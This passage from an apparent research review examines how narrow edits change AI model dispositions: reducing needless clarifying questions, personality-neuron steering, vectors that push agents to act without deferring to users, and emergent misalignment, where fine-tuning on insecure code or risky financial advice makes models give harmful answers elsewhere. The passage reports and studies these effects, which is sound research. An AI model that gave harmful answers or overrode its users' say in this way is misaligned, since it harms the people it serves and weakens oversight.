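Training the located band succeeded on Qwen. The burden fell by 84 to 86 percent, and two further training runs passed, one of them narrowly. Training all layers of Qwen introduced a new fault, in which the model repeated questions the user had already answered. But outside Qwen, training all layers passed in nine of ten runs, compared with only one of ten for the located band.

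The failures differed by model. On gemma, the edit removed every needless question by making the model act on every request, including all the ambiguous ones. Nemo moved far in the same direction. OLMo-3 still asked most of the useful questions but lost slightly more of them than the requirements allowed.

Phi-4's failures partly reflect how the researchers measured burden. They count one unit for each case the overseer watches and two more for each intervention, and divide by the number of cases:

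$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

In the first run, before the edit, the overseer watched 61 of 200 cases and intervened in 10, for a burden of $(61 + 20)/200 = 0.405$. Most of the burden came from watching, which the edit reduced only slowly. The burden therefore fell by only 28 percent, although total failures fell from 28 to 10.

### Two rules that failed to predict the outcome

The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict whether the located band would work. After the first two models, they proposed that it would work if the probe's direction and the style direction were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.12 in Qwen, where the local edit passed, and 0.52 in gemma, where it failed. But the local edit also failed in OLMo-3, where the cosine was 0.07.

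They then noticed that steering worked best at about half of the network's depth in OLMo-3, compared with about 80 percent in Qwen and Gemma. They suggested that editing there leaves too many later layers that could undo the edit's selectivity. For Nemo, both rules correctly predicted failure. For Phi-4, the cosine rule predicted that the local edit would pass, and the depth rule predicted that it would lose too many useful questions. Both were wrong, because in the first run the edit kept enough useful questions but didn't reduce the burden enough. The researchers had decided beforehand when to stop and did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

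The width of the band is a better indication of what went wrong, at least on gemma. With three layers edited, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned them as a general rule never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only with 18 of its 26 layers edited. In Qwen, 8 of 36 layers were enough. Changing a behavior only in the right cases apparently takes more capacity than changing it everywhere, and the amount needed differs between models.

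These experiments lack a random-site control for the weight edits. The comparison with all layers changes both the location and the number of trained weights, so it can't show whether the location of Qwen's band mattered. Training eight other adjacent layers might have worked as well. Zavattari and colleagues also used the same training settings for both kinds of edit. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads needed a higher learning rate, and they used one 20 times higher for a single head than for all heads. By their standard of comparing the best edit at each site, the shared settings may have understated how well edits to the located bands can work.

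Some problems don't need an edit. Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study agents that asked a question, received the answer and asked again, which happened in 45 to 67 percent of cases across three models. The agents had been unable to see their own earlier question. Once the prompt included it, the repeated asking disappeared in both models the researchers checked.

### Why location matters more for steering than for training

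Location clearly mattered when researchers steered with vectors calculated from the model's own activations. Such a vector works only where the model represents the relevant distinction and later layers respond to it. Training an edit can create the necessary signal, which would explain why randomly chosen heads in Alpaca-7B did badly with calculated vectors but well with trained edits.

The same freedom makes it easier for an edit to learn too broad a rule. In the LoRAs that Gröger and colleagues trained on traits, removing the constant part left only 33 percent of the improvement. Such an edit works mostly by pushing every input in the same direction, much like steering. It can affect inputs differently only if the original model processes them differently. Most of these models represent whether a request is clear, but their decision to ask seems not to depend on it, so a constant push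 toward acting would remove useful questions along with needless ones. That may be why useful questions were also lost on gemma, but this is a conjecture, since no one has divided the over-asking edits into constant and varying parts.

Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a weight edit at the same site will stay local. In Qwen, the researchers switched steering on only when both probes indicated it was needed, whereas a weight edit has to learn that condition. The edits to all layers show that it often can. In four of the five families, they removed most needless questions and usually kept the useful ones. For this disposition, editing all layers usually kept the change in behavior more local than a more confined edit did.

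## Whether a trait can be changed without changing what surrounds it

Editing one fact mostly leaves facts about other subjects unchanged because their keys barely overlap with the edited key. A trait has no such key, so researchers have instead looked for individual neurons that affect only one trait. If some neurons affected only agreeableness, editing them could make a model more agreeable without changing anything else.

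### How two methods choose personality neurons

Deng and colleagues call their method NPTI (neuron-based personality trait induction). They score each neuron by the share of generated tokens on which it is active (above zero) when the model answers as someone high in a trait, minus the share when it answers as someone low in it:

$$\delta = \Pr(\text{active} \mid \text{high trait}) - \Pr(\text{active} \mid \text{low trait})$$

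A neuron belongs to the high end of the trait if $\delta$ is above 0.10 and to the low end if it is below −0.10. To make the model more extraverted, they stop the low-end neurons from taking positive values and add the following amount to each high-end neuron:

$$1.4 \cdot a_{95} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(|\delta| - 0.15)}}$$

Here $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activation, a value it rarely exceeds. A neuron with a $\delta$ of 0.30 gains 1.14 times this value. Even a neuron at the threshold gains about half of it, whatever the prompt is about.

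Zheng and colleagues choose far fewer neurons. Their method, DPN-LE (dual personality neuron localization and editing), compares neuron values at the last token of 1,000 prompts that describe a person high in the trait and 1,000 that describe someone low in it. A neuron has to meet two criteria. The difference between its two averages must be among the largest 0.5 percent, and it must also be large relative to how much the neuron normally varies. For the second criterion, they use Cohen's $d$, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

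$$d = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}}{\sigma}$$

They require $d$ to be above 0.8 or below −0.8.

In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, NPTI selects an average of 21,223 neurons for the high end of a trait and 22,140 for the low end, while DPN-LE selects 711 and 713. Both methods change both groups of neurons whether they raise or lower the trait, so one intervention changes about 43,000 neurons with NPTI (roughly 9 percent of the model's MLP neurons) and 1,400 with DPN-LE (roughly 0.3 percent).

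### The cost in arithmetic

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems on which the unmodified model scores 75.4 percent. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Trait | NPTI, high | NPTI, low | DPN-LE, high | DPN-LE, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −17.6 | −66.0 | −15.6 | −5.0 |
| Conscientiousness | −5.2 | −29.3 | −5.4 | −1.7 |
| Extraversion | −14.6 | −60.3 | −6.0 | −13.2 |
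| Agreeableness | −15.1 | −33.2 | −5.8 | +1.1 |
| Neuroticism | −27.6 | −15.1 | −18.8 | −7.0 |
| Average | −16.0 | −40.8 | −10.3 | −5.1 |

On these figures, choosing neurons more strictly greatly reduces spillover but doesn't remove it. The model still loses 19 points when DPN-LE makes it neurotic. The benefit also depends on the test. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model lost 6.2 points for high settings and 8.2 for low ones with DPN-LE, slightly more than the 5.1 and 6.5 it lost with NPTI. With a second version of DPN-LE, which pushes some of its neurons less strongly, the model lost slightly less than with NPTI.

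DPN-LE was somewhat worse than NPTI at changing personality, with an average trait score of 9.11 out of 10 compared with 9.43. Its fluency score was also lower, at 9.08 compared with 9.86. But those scores come from steering strengths chosen separately for each trait and direction, most of them higher than the one used for the arithmetic test. At the strength used for arithmetic, DPN-LE scored 9.85 for fluency but 8.02 for the trait.

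That gap is larger than it looks. The trait score adds a rating for the high end to a rating for the low end, each out of 5, so an unsteered model gets about 6 (Zheng and colleagues report 5.99 for Qwen2.5-7B). If LLaMA also starts near 6, DPN-LE had changed personality only about 60 percent as much as NPTI when arithmetic was tested. Some of its smaller loss in arithmetic may come from weaker steering. A fair comparison would measure arithmetic with both methods set to change the trait by the same amount.

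A bigger problem with the NPTI figures is that Deng and colleagues found much smaller losses on GSM8K with the same model and steering strength. Their average losses were 1.0 point for high settings and 2.6 for low ones, compared with 16 and 41 in Zheng and colleagues' test. Their largest loss was 4.1 points, for low openness, where Zheng and colleagues reported a loss of 66.

The teams may have used different prompts or different rules for extracting the final answer. A model that rambles in character and doesn't give its answer in the expected form would score lower even if it could still calculate. If Deng and colleagues' figures are more reliable, NPTI damages arithmetic less than DPN-LE does, although it changes 30 times as many neurons. The case for choosing fewer neurons therefore depends heavily on one team's test of a rival method.

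Zheng and colleagues also varied the size of their own set of neurons. With the strength fixed, selecting the top 3 percent instead of the top 0.5 percent lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78 and barely raised the trait score. They conclude that a small set of highly specific neurons works better. But pushing six times as many neurons equally hard is also a much stronger intervention, and the advantage of a small set disappears when the trait scores are similar:

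| Neurons changed | Strength | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| Top 0.5% | 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 |

The smallest set gave no better fluency than a set five times as large that the researchers pushed more gently.

### What makes a neuron specific to a trait

Both methods compare the high end of a trait with the low end. This can show that a neuron responds to the trait, but not that it does nothing else. Zheng and colleagues call their selected neurons "trait-exclusive", meaning only that each one responds to one end of the trait and not the other. A neuron that is active in extraverted replies and in long division could meet both of their criteria. They suggest that future work could identify neurons that correlate with reasoning and leave them out.

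The second criterion also does little to narrow the set. In the first layer that DPN-LE edits, between 21 and 41 percent of neurons have a large enough effect size, depending on the trait. In the two cases the paper examines in detail, this criterion removed only 1 to 4 percent of the neurons that met the first one. DPN-LE therefore mostly selects the neurons whose average values differ most.

The losses could also come from the trait itself, not just from shared neurons. When Deng and colleagues made the model more neurotic, its score on a test of common-sense questions fell by 7 points. They read the answers and found that the model had become more anxious and less confident in its explanations, which they think made it less accurate. Making it more conscientious slightly improved all its scores. So a more neurotic model might do worse at arithmetic even if the neurons for neuroticism affected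 nothing else directly.

Researchers could separate these explanations by instructing an unmodified model to be neurotic and giving it the same tests. If the instruction lowered scores as much as steering did, the loss would probably come from neurotic behavior. If it lowered them far less, the steered neurons would probably be involved in more than neuroticism.

Both methods also steer the model on every prompt, even arithmetic, whereas a weight edit could in principle change its behavior only where personality matters. In the over-asking experiments, however, models edited in a located band of layers often failed to learn when to change their behavior.

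### Overlap between traits

Traits can also be hard to separate from one another. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to find five separate traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. He used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. For each trait, he trained a probe on these features and turned its weights into a steering vector.

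Yap then gave the model 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were questions to the user. The table gives the effect of each vector as Cohen's $d$, with all five at the same strength:

| Steering vector | Effect on its own measure | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +0.94 |
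| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| Risk | +0.40 | +1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.52 |

All five vectors made the model more autonomous, and each changed some other measure at least as much as the one it targeted. Yap concludes that they all mainly shift the same disposition, the model's tendency to act independently rather than defer to the user.

Some of this pattern comes from how the traits were measured. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that stops using tools altogether also counts. The persistence and risk vectors mostly suppressed tool use without replacing the questions with other actions, which makes their large effects on autonomy hard to interpret. The deference measure is the reverse of the autonomy measure, so the two can't move separately. The deference vector even lowered measured deference, possibly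 because the prompts used to create it defined deference partly as following instructions literally, whereas the measure counts questions. Yap acknowledges that the measures overlap and that he tested only one model.

The evidence for a shared disposition is better for the other three vectors, which led the model to do more by itself as well as ask less. Even so, their effects differed. At the settings that worked best, the autonomy vector raised code execution from zero to 48 percent of tool calls, while the tool-use vector made web searches 88 percent of them.

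Yap's vectors overlapped in behavior even though they were nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines of at most 0.086. Most of them act at different layers, which makes the cosines hard to compare, but perpendicular vectors can have the same effect even at one layer. Suppose $g$ is the direction in which the hidden state has to move to make the model more likely to act. For a small push $v$, the effect on that tendency is roughly

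$$\Delta \approx g^\top v$$

With $g = (0.71, 0.71)$, pushes along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but each has an effect of 0.71. Whether two traits can be separated therefore depends on both the angle between their directions and how later layers use those directions.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the Big Five traits from interfering with each other. If a researcher steers extraversion at one layer and neuroticism at a later one, a neuroticism probe trained on an unsteered model has to work on hidden states that the extraversion vector has already shifted. Hoppe and colleagues therefore train the probes in sequence. They train each later probe on a mixture of unsteered hidden states and states that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts, to find a direction that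 works in both conditions.

They tested this on LLaMA-3-8B by raising extraversion and neuroticism and lowering agreeableness, all at once. The trait scores run from 1 to 5:

| Condition | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
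| Steering at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training in sequence changed all three traits much more and damaged the text far less. In the random-site control (last row), steering at random layers raised perplexity just as much but hardly changed the traits. The choice of layer therefore matters for steering here, as it did for truthfulness when researchers calculated vectors from a model's own activations.

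The result shows that researchers can reduce interference between traits, but not that the traits are separable. Perplexity still rose by 46 percent, close to the 50 percent limit that Hoppe and colleagues had set, although scores on two standard benchmarks stayed the same. They report little interference with openness and conscientiousness, which they did not steer, but their numerical comparison omits both. They also take the lower cosines between their vectors as evidence of independent control, but Yap's results give reason to doubt that inference. The trait scores are GPT-4's ratings of short sentences in which the steered model describes itself, so they may not carry over to how that model treats a user.

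As Yap notes, the Big Five traits are also correlated in people, so an evaluator could reasonably count some shift in the other traits as part of the change rather than as spillover.

### Broad effects from a very small change

The interventions described so far targeted a general trait, but training on a narrow subject can also change a general disposition. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated messages, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. This is the reverse of the imagined edit that makes a model agreeable only about Coldplay, because training on one topic changed the models' behavior on unrelated topics.

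A tiny change to the weights can produce the effect. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a minimal version with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this by training a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Another language model rated the answers, and the share of coherent but harmful ones rose sharply. The model's responses to requests for harmful content showed no comparable change, so the training had altered some dispositions more than others.

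A rank-1 adapter has the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. It adds an outer product to a weight matrix, and the effect on an input $x$ is

$$(W + s\,ba^\top)x - Wx = s\,(a^\top x)\,b$$

where $b$ is the direction of the change, $a$ determines which inputs receive it, and $s$ is a fixed scale. In a ROME edit, $a$ is proportional to $C^{-1}k_*$, which keeps $a^\top x$ small for most ordinary inputs. Training on financial advice includes no such protection. Nothing in the objective discourages the adapter from adding $b$ to replies about cooking or relationships as well. Gröger and colleagues' finding that trait adapters work mostly by adding a constant makes this explanation more plausible, but no one in these studies has tested it on Rao and colleagues' adapter.

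### How robust the effect is

Rao and colleagues are skeptical of some claims about emergent misalignment. They trained a model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore the model's good behavior, and a second round of risky advice no longer made it misbehave. These initial results might suggest that the training had changed something superficial that is easy to repair permanently.

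They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the lasting protection disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found no change in the adapter's weights that reliably coincided with the change in behavior, although earlier work had reported a sudden transition.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and that existing demonstrations may overstate its robustness. But the length control mainly undermines the claim that realignment is quick and permanent. The misalignment still spread from financial advice to unrelated questions, which is the result that matters for behavioral locality, and Rao and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not imply the effect is absent.

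Some of the spread may come less from harmful content than from training itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a website where users vote on answers. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers contain no bad disposition that could spread, so further training may instead have weakened the effects of earlier safety training.

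### Whether training can find a narrower change

Perhaps a model could learn to give bad financial advice and nothing else, but ordinary training misses that solution. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but was clearly better aligned on other questions, which would suggest that training had found a narrower solution.

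They found no convincing pair. The gaps between runs shrank as they evaluated the models on more questions, as expected if the gaps were mostly noise. In most of their comparisons across models and datasets, the better a model learned its narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became. They cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who compared a narrow solution with a general one and found the general one much easier to reach.

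The damage was partly predictable, though. Average harmlessness could range from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. Zhang and colleagues could account for 20 to 50 percent of this kind of variation from the model's activations on each question before the narrow training. They also found that narrow training shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, a test prompt's shift was more like those of the training prompts if its activations had overlapped more with theirs before training.

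This resembles what happens with facts, where an edit disturbs another fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, but the amount of overlap differs. A question about Marseille has a quite different key from one about the Space Needle, while requests for advice about money, health and boredom may all lead the model to use the same representation of how to treat the person asking.

Researchers can steer training toward a narrow solution by penalizing changes to other behavior, as ROME does to limit essence drift. But the penalty protects only the behavior they include in it, and a trait has no clear set of neighboring prompts to include.

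### Entanglement as a cause of spillover

The studies of neurons, steering vectors and adapters all suggest that changing a trait also changes other behavior because the two share parts of the network. None tests this directly, because none varies how much is shared. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied this overlap for knowledge of biology.

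The researchers trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only these reserved components. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved components off so that the model learned to work without them. The share of training that followed these rules varied across the six models from none to all. As that share increased, the models' hidden states for biology and other subjects grew further apart, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent.

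Wybitul and colleagues then made every model forget biology, using the same data and the same three unlearning methods:

- WGA trains the model to predict biology text worse and other text better.
- RMU pushes the hidden states for biology text toward random directions and holds those for other text near their original values.
- WDR trains the model on other text while moving its weights as far as possible from where they started.

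They compared the models at the same level of forgetting and measured how much worse each had become at predicting text on unrelated subjects. With WGA and RMU, the damage was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the ordinary one. With WDR, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. One exception was that, with RMU, a model with only 20 percent of the special training did as well as the most disentangled ones.

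Unlearning did more damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects that share the most with biology. The unlearning methods trained only on biology and unrelated text, so no training preserved knowledge of these related subjects. With WGA and WDR, the more disentangled models were again damaged less.

This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the spillover, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It isn't conclusive because, as the researchers acknowledge, the special training may have changed other properties too. The training concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of components, so the knowledge becomes more localized as well as less entangled. The unlearning methods received no information about those components, but they might still have worked better because the knowledge was concentrated.

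The same mechanism could plausibly apply to traits. If agreeableness and error correction use the same representations, a better editing method can prevent only some of the damage, and the rest depends on how the model was trained. That would fit the losses that remained after Zheng and colleagues narrowed their set of neurons. But the experiment used very small models and tested how well they forget a subject, which is quite different from changing how a large model behaves in conversation.

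The experiment also relied on biology having its own articles, which made up about 4 percent of the training text. The researchers could label these articles, train chosen weights on them, and compare the model's hidden states on them with those on everything else. Researchers can't isolate a trait such as agreeableness by sorting texts, because warmth and accuracy show in the same replies. A comparable experiment would need pairs of replies that differ in warmth but match in content, and a way to train chosen weights on only that difference.
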